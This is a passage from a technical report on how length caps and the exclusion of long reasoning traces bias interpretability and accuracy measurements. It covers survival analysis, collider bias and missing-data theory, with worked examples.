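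In the puzzle experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the correct solution to small puzzles early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. So even in traces of the same length, the second half may be full of needless checking or may contain the step that solves the problem.

### Loops

The longest traces may contain almost no reasoning. In Chen's study, 31 of 45,000 responses reached the cap of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended in an exact loop, with one passage repeating throughout the last 4,096 tokens. In four cases the passage was a single token. The two reasoning models produced 22 of the loops, and the other three came from Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model.

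A loop's recorded length depends on the cap and has little to do with the question. Loops also use a disproportionate amount of computing power. Nano's nine capped responses were 0.06% of its responses but made up 11.4% of the sum of squared lengths. If the computing power needed for an analysis grows with the square of the length, about a ninth of it would go to those nine responses.

Very long outputs can remove a whole model from a study. Chen planned to include Llama-3.1-8B, another model without a reasoning mode. It finished 4,354 responses within 12 minutes, then slowed to about one a minute. Chen stopped the run after three hours with more than 10,000 responses left. Nobody inspected the output, so it isn't known whether loops caused the slowdown.

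Repetition can also be less extreme. On the Cortes test, Wang found that the share of five-word sequences that were repeated was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in correct traces of similar length. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces instead contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm". A length limit that removes failed traces would therefore remove mostly repetition on the Cortes test and mostly hesitation on the visual puzzles.

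### Generous caps and tight limits

A generation cap of 65,536 tokens removes almost nothing except loops. Many interpretability studies use analysis limits of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, which remove a very different set of traces. Chen's figures allow estimates of how several limits would affect the same responses.

| Limit (tokens) | Nano: share removed | Nano: correct among those removed | Super: share removed | Super: correct among those removed |
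|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 50% | over 90% | over 50% | over 90% |
| 4,000 | 6 to 50% | over 50% | 9 to 50% | over 60% |
| 8,192 | 6 to 9% | 53 to 70% | 9 to 11% | 64 to 79% |
| 65,536 | 0.06% | none scored | 0.11% | none scored |

The first row comes from the median lengths of 1,890 tokens for Nano and 2,249 for Super. Chen reports that a cap of 8,192 tokens would have lost 4.64% of correct answers for Nano and 7.33% for Super. More than half of each model's wrong responses were also longer than that. The ranges for 4,000 tokens are wide because the published figures include no percentile between the median and the 99th, which was 18,096 tokens for Nano and 22,804 for Super. These lengths include the final answer, so a limit on the trace alone would remove somewhat fewer traces.

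Most of the responses that an 8,192-token limit removes are correct, but wrong answers are heavily overrepresented among them, since only 3.9% of all responses were wrong. A 1,000-token limit mostly removes ordinary successful work on problems that are easy for these models. A limit therefore removes a mixture of hard problems, recoveries from error, needless checking and loops. None of these studies measures the share of each, and the mixture changes with the limit, the model and the task. On the AIME problems, a limit of 2,000 words, or very roughly 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, would leave almost none of Qwen3-8B's reasoning to study.

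## How leaving out long traces produces bias

How far a length limit distorts an average depends on how many traces it removes and how different those traces are. Suppose a study measures how much accuracy changes when researchers ablate an attention head, and wants the mean change over all traces. Let $d$ be the share of traces dropped, $\bar{y}_K$ the mean over kept traces and $\bar{y}_D$ the mean over dropped ones. The mean over all traces is

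$$\bar{y} = (1-d)\,\bar{y}_K + d\,\bar{y}_D,$$

and subtracting it from the kept mean gives the bias:

$$\bar{y}_K - \bar{y} = d\,(\bar{y}_K - \bar{y}_D).$$

Survey statisticians use the same identity to calculate the bias from people who don't respond. In *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, Groves and Couper give an example in which respondents spend an average of $201 a quarter on clothing. If 40% of people don't respond and they spend an average of $228, the survey's average is $10.80 too low. If only 5% don't respond but they spend an average of $501, it is $15 too low. Leaving out a few very unusual cases can therefore bias an average more than leaving out many ordinary ones.

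### When missing traces reverse a result

If the kept traces show a positive mean effect, the effect over all traces is negative only when

$$\bar{y}_D < -\frac{1-d}{d}\,\bar{y}_K.$$

The table applies this to a kept mean of +0.10. The last column gives the dropped mean at which the overall effect would be half the published one.

| Share dropped | Overall effect is negative if the dropped mean is below | Overall effect is +0.05 if the dropped mean is |
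|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| 20% | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| 31% | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0 |
| 78% | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The 31% row matches the share of traces that Merzouk and colleagues lost from the OpenThoughts-1k test set, and the 78% row matches the share that a 5,000-word limit removes from Qwen3-8B's AIME traces. If 20% of traces are dropped, they would reverse the result only if they had a strong effect in the opposite direction, with a mean at least 0.50 below that of the kept traces (the tipping point). If 50% are dropped and those traces show no effect, the true effect is half the published one.

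### Meng's formula

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error as a product of three terms:

$$\bar{y}_K - \bar{y} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $f = 1-d$ is the share of traces kept, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement $y$ over all traces. $R$ is 1 for each trace the study keeps and 0 for each trace it leaves out. The correlation between $R$ and $y$ over all traces is $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

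The error equals $\text{Cov}(R,y)/f$. The covariance is $\rho\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ by the definition of a correlation, which gives Meng's formula. It also equals $f(1-f)(\bar{y}_K - \bar{y}_D)$, which gives the earlier one. Both formulas are exact and need no assumptions about how the traces went missing.

Meng's version makes it easy to compare a biased sample with a random one. Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 traces and keeps the 8,000 shortest, and accuracy is 0.9 among the kept traces and 0.5 among the rest. True accuracy is 0.82, so the error is 0.08 and $\rho$ is about 0.42. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.893 to 0.907, which excludes the true value. A random sample of $n$ traces has an average squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, which equals $0.08^2$ when $n$ is about 23. The 8,000 kept traces therefore estimate average accuracy about as well as 23 random ones.

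Generating more traces under the same limit narrows the interval but leaves the error at 0.08. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that researchers can't estimate $\rho$ from the kept sample alone. Even if they have the full text of the dropped traces, they can calculate $\rho$ only for properties of the text, not for measurements of the model's internals.

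$\rho$ is also a poor way to compare the harm done by two limits. *Big data, big problems* (2021) cautions that it can rise without any increase in sampling bias. It can also barely change while the error grows. If the researcher in the example kept only half the traces, and accuracy was still 0.9 on the kept traces and 0.5 on the omitted ones, $\rho$ would rise only from 0.42 to 0.44, but the error would rise from 0.08 to 0.20.

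### Counting traces or tokens

The share of data lost depends on whether the study averages over traces, tokens or attention entries. Suppose 80 traces have 4,000 tokens each and 20 have 24,000. Dropping the 20 long traces removes 20% of the traces but 60% of the tokens (480,000 of 800,000). It also removes 90% of the entries in the attention patterns, because the number of entries grows with the square of the trace length.

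The same limit can therefore be fairly safe for a per-trace average and dangerous for a per-token average. If the kept traces average +0.10, the dropped traces would have to average below −0.40 to make the overall mean negative. If the kept tokens average +0.10, the dropped tokens would only have to average below −0.07.

If the researcher instead cut every trace to its first 4,000 tokens, they could report analyzing all 100 traces. The analysis would still leave out half the tokens, all of them from the later parts of long traces.

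### Interventions inside a kept trace

When researchers change something inside a trace and compare the result with the original trace, the length limit can't create a false effect for that trace. But the average effect may differ in the traces they dropped.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied why a model stops or carries on after it has proposed an answer. After each proposal, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations at low-confidence proposals from those at high-confidence ones to get a direction. They could then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations or subtracting it from them. In Olmo 3 32B, adding the direction at a single token lowered the probability of a next word such as "Wait" or "But" by 0.22 on average,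 and subtracting it raised that probability by 0.36.

The study included only traces that reached a final answer within 32,768 tokens. It lists between 3,025 and 3,202 traces per model. If four traces were sampled for every available question, there were originally 3,312 per model, which suggests a loss of 3 to 9%, with the smallest loss for Olmo. A loss of 3% is too small to reverse an average change of 0.22, since a probability can't change by more than 1. But the share of answer proposals lost may be larger. Olmo's traces with three or more different answers contained 27 proposals on average, compared with 9 for those with a single answer, so unfinished traces may also have contained many proposals.

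Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablation and activation patching support claims about average effects over the prompts tested. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One common pattern was generalizing from a single dataset. Researchers would be doing the same if they studied only traces that fit in memory and stated their finding as a fact about the model.

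Leaving out long traces changes the average effect if some characteristic, such as problem difficulty, affects both the size of the effect and the chance that a trace is kept. Suppose steering works well on easy problems and poorly on hard ones. A length limit that removes mostly hard problems then makes steering look more effective than it is, even though every individual measurement is correct. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* describes this kind of bias in genetics.

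### Comparisons between kept traces

Comparing different traces is riskier. Groves and Couper show that subtracting one group's average from another's generally cancels the two biases only if both groups lose the same share of cases and their dropped cases differ from their kept ones by the same amount.

Correct and wrong traces clearly fail the first condition. In Chen's data, a cap of 8,192 tokens would have removed about 5% of Nemotron Nano's correct answers and more than half of its wrong ones. Suppose an internal measurement averages 0.5 in kept correct traces and 0.3 in kept wrong ones, and its average is 0.5 higher in the dropped traces of each group. If the cap drops 5% of correct traces and 50% of wrong ones, the averages over all traces are 0.525 for correct traces and 0.55 for wrong ones. The measurement is then slightly lower in correct traces overall, but clearly higher in them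 when only the kept traces are counted.

Even a comparison within the kept traces can suggest a cause that doesn't exist. Suppose half the problems are hard, and the model backtracks on half of the easy problems and half of the hard ones. It solves 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, whether or not it backtracks. Only hard problems with backtracking produce long traces, and the study drops those traces. In the remaining traces, the model solves 90% of problems when it backtracks and 70% when it doesn't, so backtracking appears to improve accuracy.

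| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Accuracy, all traces | Accuracy, short traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 0.9, short | 0.5, short | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Backtracking | 0.9, short | 0.5, long | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Backtracking has no true effect on accuracy, but among the short traces it appears to raise accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9. This happens because every short trace with backtracking comes from an easy problem, while half of those without it come from hard ones. Making the model backtrack more would not improve its answers, even on the problems the study kept.

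The problem is hard to detect from overall accuracy, which rises only from 0.70 to 0.77 when the study drops the long traces. Dropping only half of them would still produce some bias, making accuracy appear to be 0.77 with backtracking and 0.70 without it.

Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, as backtracking and difficulty both affect length here. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) shows that many biases in medical research have this structure. In a classic example, two diseases are unrelated in the population, but each makes a person more likely to be admitted to hospital, so the two are associated among hospital patients. The same happens when a study selects cases by a variable that is affected by both the suspected cause and something else that influences the outcome, such as backtracking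 and difficulty in the example above.

Comparing only problems of equal difficulty would remove part of the bias. On easy problems, the kept traces correctly show an accuracy of 0.9 with and without backtracking. On hard problems, no kept trace contains backtracking, so the two accuracies can't be compared, even by reweighting the kept traces.

For the traces they kept, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues also measured how far the activations at each answer proposal pointed in the confidence direction, and correlated this with whether the model then stopped. The correlation was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen 3 32B, but zero for a distilled model. Leaving out unfinished traces removes only proposals after which the model carried on. If the model was often confident at those proposals, the true correlation is weaker than the published one. If it was mostly unsure, the bias is smaller or in the opposite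 direction.

### Interventions that change length

Steering over many tokens can change a trace's length, and therefore whether the study keeps it. When Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues applied weak steering towards confidence from the first token, responses became 8 to 20% shorter, depending on the model. Steering away from confidence after a proposal partway through the trace added about 2,500 tokens on average. With very strong steering, the text often degenerated and ran to the token limit without an answer.

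In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. Seventy are easy, with short traces and an accuracy of 0.9. Thirty are hard, with traces over the limit and an accuracy of 0.5. Steering shortens 20 of the hard traces to under the limit but doesn't change whether any answer is right.

| Traces included | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
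| Finished traces only | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| All traces, unfinished ones counted as wrong | 0.63 | 0.73 | +0.10 |
| All traces, with no limit | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |

Steering lets the model finish more traces, including some on hard problems that were missing before, so a researcher who used only finished traces would conclude that steering does harm. Counting unfinished traces as incorrect instead measures how often the model succeeds within the limit, which steering improves because more traces finish.

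Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, call the quantity in the first row a net treatment difference. It compares the cases that would be in the sample if everyone received the treatment with those that would be if nobody did. Their example is a workplace program that reduces sick days but also changes who stays at the company. An employer may well want to know the net difference among its staff, but that difference is generally not the program's effect on any fixed group of people. Likewise, the difference among finished traces is not the effect of steering on any fixed group of questions.

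Randomly assigning the treatment doesn't solve this, as Hernán and colleagues explain with a trial of HIV drugs. Some treated patients drop out because of side effects, and patients with more advanced disease drop out because they are too ill to attend. The treated patients who remain therefore tend to have less advanced disease than the untreated patients who remain, which makes a useless drug look protective.

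Interpretability researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the same question with and without the treatment. In the example, 70 questions finish under both conditions, and accuracy on them is 0.9 in each. Restricting the comparison to those questions correctly measures the treatment's effect on them, but not its effect on the hard questions.

*ChainSearch* (2026) also reports how many traces became longer and how many became shorter for 256 test problems. This helps because the average length can stay the same while steering moves some traces over the limit and others under it. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), weaker steering changed the length of the reasoning with little effect on accuracy, and under 1% of outputs were loops. At higher strengths, the extra length no longer came from meaningful computation. At those strengths, a study that discards capped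 traces would lose the clearest evidence that the intervention had broken the model.

Resampling can have the same problem. If replacing a sentence makes more continuations reach the generation cap, and the researcher discards those, the batches with and without the original sentence are no longer comparable.

### When exclusion does no harm

Dropping traces doesn't bias an average if the dropped traces have the same mean as the kept ones. The two means are equal on average if traces go missing at random, for example because another program was using the graphics card's memory. They can be equal for one measurement and differ for another on the same traces, so researchers who check one measurement learn little about the rest.

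Exclusion can also be harmless when it depends only on variables that the analysis takes into account. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* explains that the remaining cases are still representative within each combination of those variables. If a study drops traces purely by length and plots a measurement against length, the curve is still correct up to the limit. Extending it past the limit requires assuming that the pattern continues. However, adding length to the analysis doesn't remove collider bias. In the coin-flip example, backtracking still appears to help even though all the kept traces are short.

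If the chance of dropping a trace depends only on whether its answer is correct, the difference in accuracy between two groups of traces is generally biased, but the odds ratio is not. Suppose a feature is active in 60 of 100 correct traces and 30 of 100 wrong ones. Accuracy is 67% when the feature is active and 36% when it isn't, a gap of 30 points. Dropping half of the wrong traces at random changes these figures to 80% and 53%, a gap of 27 points, but the odds ratio stays at 3.5. According to *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, the odds ratio is generally biased too if exclusion depends on the feature as well as the outcome. With a length limit, exclusion probably depends on both whenever the feature is related to backtracking.

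Even selecting on a collider doesn't always bias a comparison. Whether it does can depend on how the two causes combine, which is the subject of *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*. In the coin-flip example, suppose instead that backtracking halves a trace's chance of being kept, and difficulty halves it again. Two-thirds of the kept traces then come from easy problems, with or without backtracking. Accuracy is 0.77 in both groups, which is higher than it would be if all traces were kept, but the comparison correctly shows that backtracking has no effect.

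Finally, some claims don't depend on an average over all traces. If a study shows that a model used a particular circuit in one short trace, that finding holds whatever the model does in longer traces. The longer traces matter once the researchers claim that the model usually uses that circuit.

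## Treating unfinished traces as censored data

When a trace reaches the generation cap, researchers lose its ending and its answer, but they still know that its full length exceeds the cap. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can use this partial information, with token counts in place of survival times and finishing in place of death. These methods can estimate how long traces are and how many end correctly within a given length, but they can't recover what would have happened inside the model after the cap.

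### Censoring and truncation

Suppose a model generates 100 traces under a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 30 of them are cut off at the cap. The researcher then has exact lengths for 70 traces. The other 30 lengths are right-censored, which means the researcher knows only that they exceed the cap.

If the researcher deletes the 30 capped traces and keeps no record of them, the data are truncated in the statistical sense. For example, if half of the 70 remaining traces are shorter than 1,500 tokens, then 35% of all the traces are, but readers can work this out only if they know that 30 were deleted. Reporting how many traces reached the cap, as Merzouk and colleagues did, is enough to make the data censored instead of truncated.

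Censoring is informative if the traces that researchers stop following would have run longer or shorter than similar traces they continue to follow. This would happen if a researcher stopped traces by hand whenever the model seemed stuck. Using the same length cap for every trace doesn't cause this problem, because the cutoff doesn't depend on what a trace contains.

### The survival curve

The survival curve $S(t)$ gives the probability that a trace is longer than $t$ tokens. The Kaplan–Meier estimator calculates it from a mixture of exact and censored lengths:

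$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of traces that finish at length $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that the model was still writing just before that point. Each factor is the share of those traces that continue past $t_i$.

Suppose a researcher pools three traces from each of two experiments. The first experiment has a cap of 4,000 tokens. Two of its traces finish, at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the third reaches the cap. The second experiment has a cap of 8,000 tokens. Two of its traces finish, at 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the third reaches the cap.

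| Length (tokens) | Traces still running | Traces finishing | Share continuing | $\hat{S}(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |

The trace capped at 4,000 tokens counts as still running up to that point, then drops out of the calculation. In effect, the two remaining traces share its weight, so each counts as one and a half traces. The estimated share of traces longer than 5,000 tokens is 25%. Using only the four finished traces would give 0%, and treating the capped lengths as complete would give 17%.

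Sharing the weight this way is justified only if the capped trace was as likely to keep going as the two that continued. *Long-Term Mortality Following STN-DBS in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) states the same assumption for patients who leave a study. The assumption would fail if the researcher used the lower cap for easier questions, as Ko and colleagues did when they set a different cap for each benchmark. A capped trace on an easy question may have been nearly finished, and the estimator would then overestimate trace lengths.

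Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, tested the estimator on chatbot conversations. The prompt and response shared a 512-token window, so a longer prompt left less room for the response. Nagpal started from complete conversations and treated a response as censored if it would not have fitted in the window. The estimates could therefore be compared with the true share of responses of up to 256 tokens, which was 0.491.

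| Method | Estimate, training data | Estimate, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Drop censored responses | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Treat censored responses as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |

Dropping the censored responses gave the largest error because it removed mostly long ones. Kaplan–Meier came closest but slightly overestimated response length, possibly because conversations with long prompts tended to have shorter responses, which would make the censoring informative.

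### When every trace has the same cap

Most studies in this report set one cap for a whole set of traces, and Kaplan–Meier then adds nothing. Before the cap, a trace can leave the calculation only by finishing, so the number still running after one finish is the number still running before the next. The numerators and denominators cancel:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \frac{n_2}{n_1}\times\frac{n_3}{n_2}\times\cdots = \frac{\text{traces longer than } t}{\text{all traces}}.$$

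This is just the observed share, which a researcher could have counted directly. It's correct up to the cap, as long as the capped traces stay in the denominator.

On the OpenThoughts-1k test set, 31% of texts reached Merzouk and colleagues' cap of 1,024 tokens, so the survival curve ends there at 0.31, with no data beyond it. The median length can still be read from the curve because more than half of the texts finished. The mean can't, because it equals the area under the whole curve, including the part beyond the cap. Researchers can fit a formula to the observed part and extend it, but the result depends on which formula they choose.

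The curve can look quite different beyond one cap than beyond another. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared caps of 32K and 64K tokens for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Similar shares of responses reached each cap, so most of those that passed 32K also passed 64K. By contrast, *GVS5H* (2026) raised the cap for Qwen3.8-27B on coding problems from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, and the model's score rose by 3.2 points, evidently because some of its long responses needed more tokens to finish.

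Researchers can apply a lower cap to existing traces to see what it would have removed. Chen did this and found that a cap of 32,768 tokens would have removed only two correct answers from one Nemotron model and five from the other. Most of the responses that reached 65,536 tokens were loops, but researchers can't tell from the same data how many would eventually have been correct.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

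A survival curve doesn't separate finished traces with right answers from those with wrong ones. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) do this in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* with a framework called CRATER. It uses competing risks, a method for studying patients who can die from any of several causes. Here the competing events are finishing correctly and finishing incorrectly, and a response that reaches the cap is censored.

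They illustrate this with three responses by Qwen3-8B to one question, which asks for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. The first response finds the right answer, 97, in 1,478 tokens. In the second, the model miscalculates the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33, rejects 97 and answers 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the third, it tests small primes one at a time and is still working on 43 when it reaches the 4,096-token cap. A study that included only finished responses would record one success and one failure, and leave out the third response.

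The framework's basic quantities are two cause-specific hazards. The hazard $h_1(t)$ is the rate at which responses that are still unfinished at length $t$ finish correctly, and $h_2(t)$ is the rate at which they finish incorrectly. Together they determine the share still unfinished and the share that has finished in each way:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t [h_1(u)+h_2(u)]\,du\right), \qquad F_k(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,h_k(u)\,du.$$

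For each length up to $t$, the second formula multiplies the chance that a trace gets that far unfinished by the rate of finishing in way $k$ at that length, then sums the results. The shares $F_1$, $F_2$ and $S$ always add up to 1.

An invented example with 100 responses shows the calculation in two steps.

| Tokens | Unfinished at start | Finish correctly | Finish incorrectly | Accuracy among all finished so far |
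|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 78% |

In each step, half of the unfinished responses finish correctly, so the share correct by 2,000 tokens is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Treating wrong answers as censored and applying Kaplan–Meier to the correct ones overestimates this share as $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, because it assumes that the first ten wrong responses could still have finished correctly later, although they had already ended.

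Jiang and colleagues estimate the hazards from both finished and capped responses. A finished response contributes the probability of lasting to its recorded length and then ending as it did. A capped response contributes only the probability of lasting to the cap. Each hazard depends on ten numbers calculated from the question's text and on the number of tokens written so far, with a separate curve for each model.

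They collected ten responses from each of ten models to 2,787 MATH questions. Only 9,523 of the 278,700 responses (3.42%) reached the cap, but thinking mode was off, so these were mostly ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than full reasoning traces. The censored share can be much larger. In *GlyphBench* (2026), 22.55% of one model's responses reached a cap of 32K tokens, and reinforcement learning cut this to 6.54%. Comparing only the model's finished responses from before and after that training would leave out a much larger share of the responses from before it.

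Jiang and colleagues fitted the framework to about half of the questions and tested it on the rest. The squared error of its predicted probabilities, averaged over all lengths up to the cap, was 0.0910, compared with 0.0996 for a version that ignored both the question and the number of tokens written. The predictions were less accurate within difficulty levels. Correct answers to the easiest questions at first came sooner than predicted, and those to the hardest came later. At the cap, the framework also predicted too few wrong answers and too many unfinished responses.

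These predictions can be used to choose a model and a cap for each question. The main test used hypothetical prices that rose with model size. Choosing this way cost 53% less than sending every question to Gemma4-31B, while the share answered correctly fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. When every model had the same base price, it saved only 6 to 12%.

### Accuracy among finished responses

Many studies report accuracy only for finished responses, which is $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$ in this notation. The denominator changes with the cap and differs between models. The table uses Jiang and colleagues' counts for the test questions, with 13,870 responses per model.

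| Model | Reached the cap | Correct, among finished | Correct, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7% | 74.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7% | 97.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 6.8% | 98.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% |

Among finished responses, Qwen3.5 9B looks slightly more accurate than Gemma4 31B, but across all responses it finishes with a correct answer 9 percentage points less often. Most of Qwen3.5 9B's failures are unfinished responses, while nearly all of Qwen2.5 7B's are wrong answers. An interpretability study of failed traces that used only finished responses would therefore include nearly all of Qwen2.5 7B's failures but fewer than a fifth of Qwen3.5 9B's.

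The gap is larger with thinking mode on. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with a cap of 512 tokens for the trace and answer together. Only 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. For the rest, the researchers extracted an answer from the unfinished text, usually by taking the last number in it, and 31.8% of these were correct. Overall accuracy was therefore

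$$0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 56.9\%.$$

The 99.0% describes questions that the model could finish quickly, and says little about how reliable its reasoning is in general.

An answer taken from an unfinished trace also can't be treated as the answer the model would eventually have given. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) stopped models 25 tokens before the limit and inserted a message telling them that time was up. This raised accuracy compared with cutting the text off. It's a sensible way to measure what a model can do within a limit, but the message changes what the model writes. A researcher who filled in missing outcomes this way would be mixing answers the model reached by itself with answers it gave when interrupted.

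### Survivor averaging

Interpretability researchers often plot the average of an internal measurement against token position. At position $t$, the average can include only traces that are at least $t$ tokens long. Shorter traces drop out as $t$ increases, so the average can rise or fall even if the measurement never changes within any single trace.

*Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four people who take a yearly test of mental functioning from age 70. One person scores 90 every year, and another declines from 84 to 74 over five years. The other two decline faster and die before they turn 73. A straight line fitted to all the scores rises by 0.92 points a year, although nobody improves.

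The change in an average between two positions $s$ and $t$ has two parts. Let $m_i(t)$ be the measurement in trace $i$ at position $t$, let $\bar{m}(t)$ be its average over traces that reach $t$, and let $\bar{m}_t(s)$ be the average at the earlier position $s$ over only those traces that later reach $t$. Then

$$\bar{m}(t) - \bar{m}(s) = \underbrace{[\bar{m}(t) - \bar{m}_t(s)]}_{\text{change within traces}} + \underbrace{[\bar{m}_t(s) - \bar{m}(s)]}_{\text{change in the group}}.$$

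In the example, the average rises from 70.25 at age 72 to 84 at age 73. The two survivors declined by 1 point on average, but the loss of the two weakest people raised the group average by 14.75 points.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found this effect in a probing study. Linear probes predicted from a model's activations whether its answer to a MATH problem would be correct. The probes became less accurate at later positions, apparently because the sample changed rather than because the activations carried less information about correctness. The sample shrank from 1,500 traces at the fourth token to 566 at token 512, and the remaining problems were harder. Within the easy and hard groups, accuracy stayed nearly constant.

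The generation cap was also 512 tokens, which complicates this result. All 566 traces at the last position had therefore reached the cap, and David doesn't explain how the study scored them. If unfinished traces counted as wrong, the cap contributed to the surplus of wrong answers at late positions.

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that the average log probability of a token rises steadily with its position in a response. The paper attributes this to the model growing more confident as it writes, which gives longer responses a higher average. But longer responses may instead have more predictable tokens throughout, in which case the curve would rise simply because only longer responses reach the later positions. Plotting separate curves for responses of different lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

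Dropping long traces adds a second distortion. If a study drops every trace over 4,000 tokens, every remaining trace that reaches position 3,900 is within 100 tokens of its end. Suppose trace lengths are spread evenly from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the model's confidence is 0.4 until the last 500 tokens of each trace, then 0.9.

| Position | Average confidence, all traces | Average confidence, traces over 4,000 tokens dropped |
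|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 3,900 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The second column would not change if the researcher kept only the first 4,000 tokens of every trace. For this kind of curve, shortening long traces is therefore much safer than dropping them. In Merzouk and colleagues' data, which exclude every text that reached 1,024 tokens, a token at position 1,000 always has fewer than 24 tokens after it. A probe for remaining length could do well there just by detecting the position.

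Kurland and colleagues describe several other ways to analyze such data, for different questions. Grouping traces by their final length shows how the measurement changes within short and long traces. Counting back from the end shows what happens as the model approaches its answer. Both methods require each trace's full length, so neither works for capped traces unless those traces form their own group. A researcher can also report, at each position, the share of all traces that are still running and have a given property, which keeps finished traces in the denominator.

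Some standard statistical models instead extend each person's trend past death. Kurland and colleagues fitted one to data on 3,814 older people. For people who had joined at age 70, it gave an expected score of 77 at age 79, while the fitted average for those still alive was 87. The same statistical model would extend a trace that finished at 1,000 tokens to position 2,000, where the trace has no activations. If a trace was capped, however, the language model would probably have gone on to produce activations at later positions, which the researcher doesn't have.

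### Traces that finished but did not fit in memory

The analogy with survival data does not apply to traces that finished but were too long to analyze. Researchers know the lengths of these traces, so they can draw the survival curve by counting. Estimating the missing internal measurements is a missing-data problem, which requires a model of how those measurements relate to observed features such as the question, the text and the length.

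Treating a finished trace as censored at the analysis limit would discard information. Suppose a 20,000-token trace reached a correct answer, but the analysis stopped at 4,000 tokens. Recording it as "longer than 4,000, outcome unknown" would discard its true length and its answer, and the internal measurements after token 4,000 would still be missing.

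## Selection models and reweighting

Suppose a study has the text and length of every trace, but an internal measurement only for traces of up to 4,000 tokens. Two standard ways to correct an average for the missing values are reweighting, which counts some kept traces more than others, and selection models, which add a term to a regression to account for how the sample arose. Both work best when traces go missing partly by chance. Under a fixed length limit, length alone determines which traces are missing, so researchers who want to describe longer traces have to extrapolate a trend from the shorter ones.

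### Three kinds of missing data

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when analysts can ignore the process that caused their data to be missing. Statisticians now divide missing data into three categories based on that work.

| Category | The chance of keeping a trace depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the trace | A researcher deletes one measurement in ten by lottery to save disk space |
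| Missing at random | Only what the researcher has recorded | Half of the traces over 4,000 tokens fail by chance, and the researcher has recorded every length |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, even among traces with identical records | The study counts active features, and the analysis runs out of memory when there are too many |

The name of the second category, "missing at random", is misleading because the loss can be completely systematic. A study that drops every trace over 4,000 tokens still meets the definition if it has recorded the lengths. Length alone determines whether the study kept a trace, so knowing the internal measurement as well would not improve the prediction.

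Rubin showed that analysts who use likelihood or Bayesian methods can then generally leave the missing-data process out of their model. The average over kept traces can still be wrong, and analysts still need to know how the measurement varies with length, including at lengths with no measurements. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, warn that people may misread Rubin's result as "a broad licence" to ignore missing data. They also note that Rubin's paper never used the term "missing completely at random", and that later authors have defined "missing at random" inconsistently.

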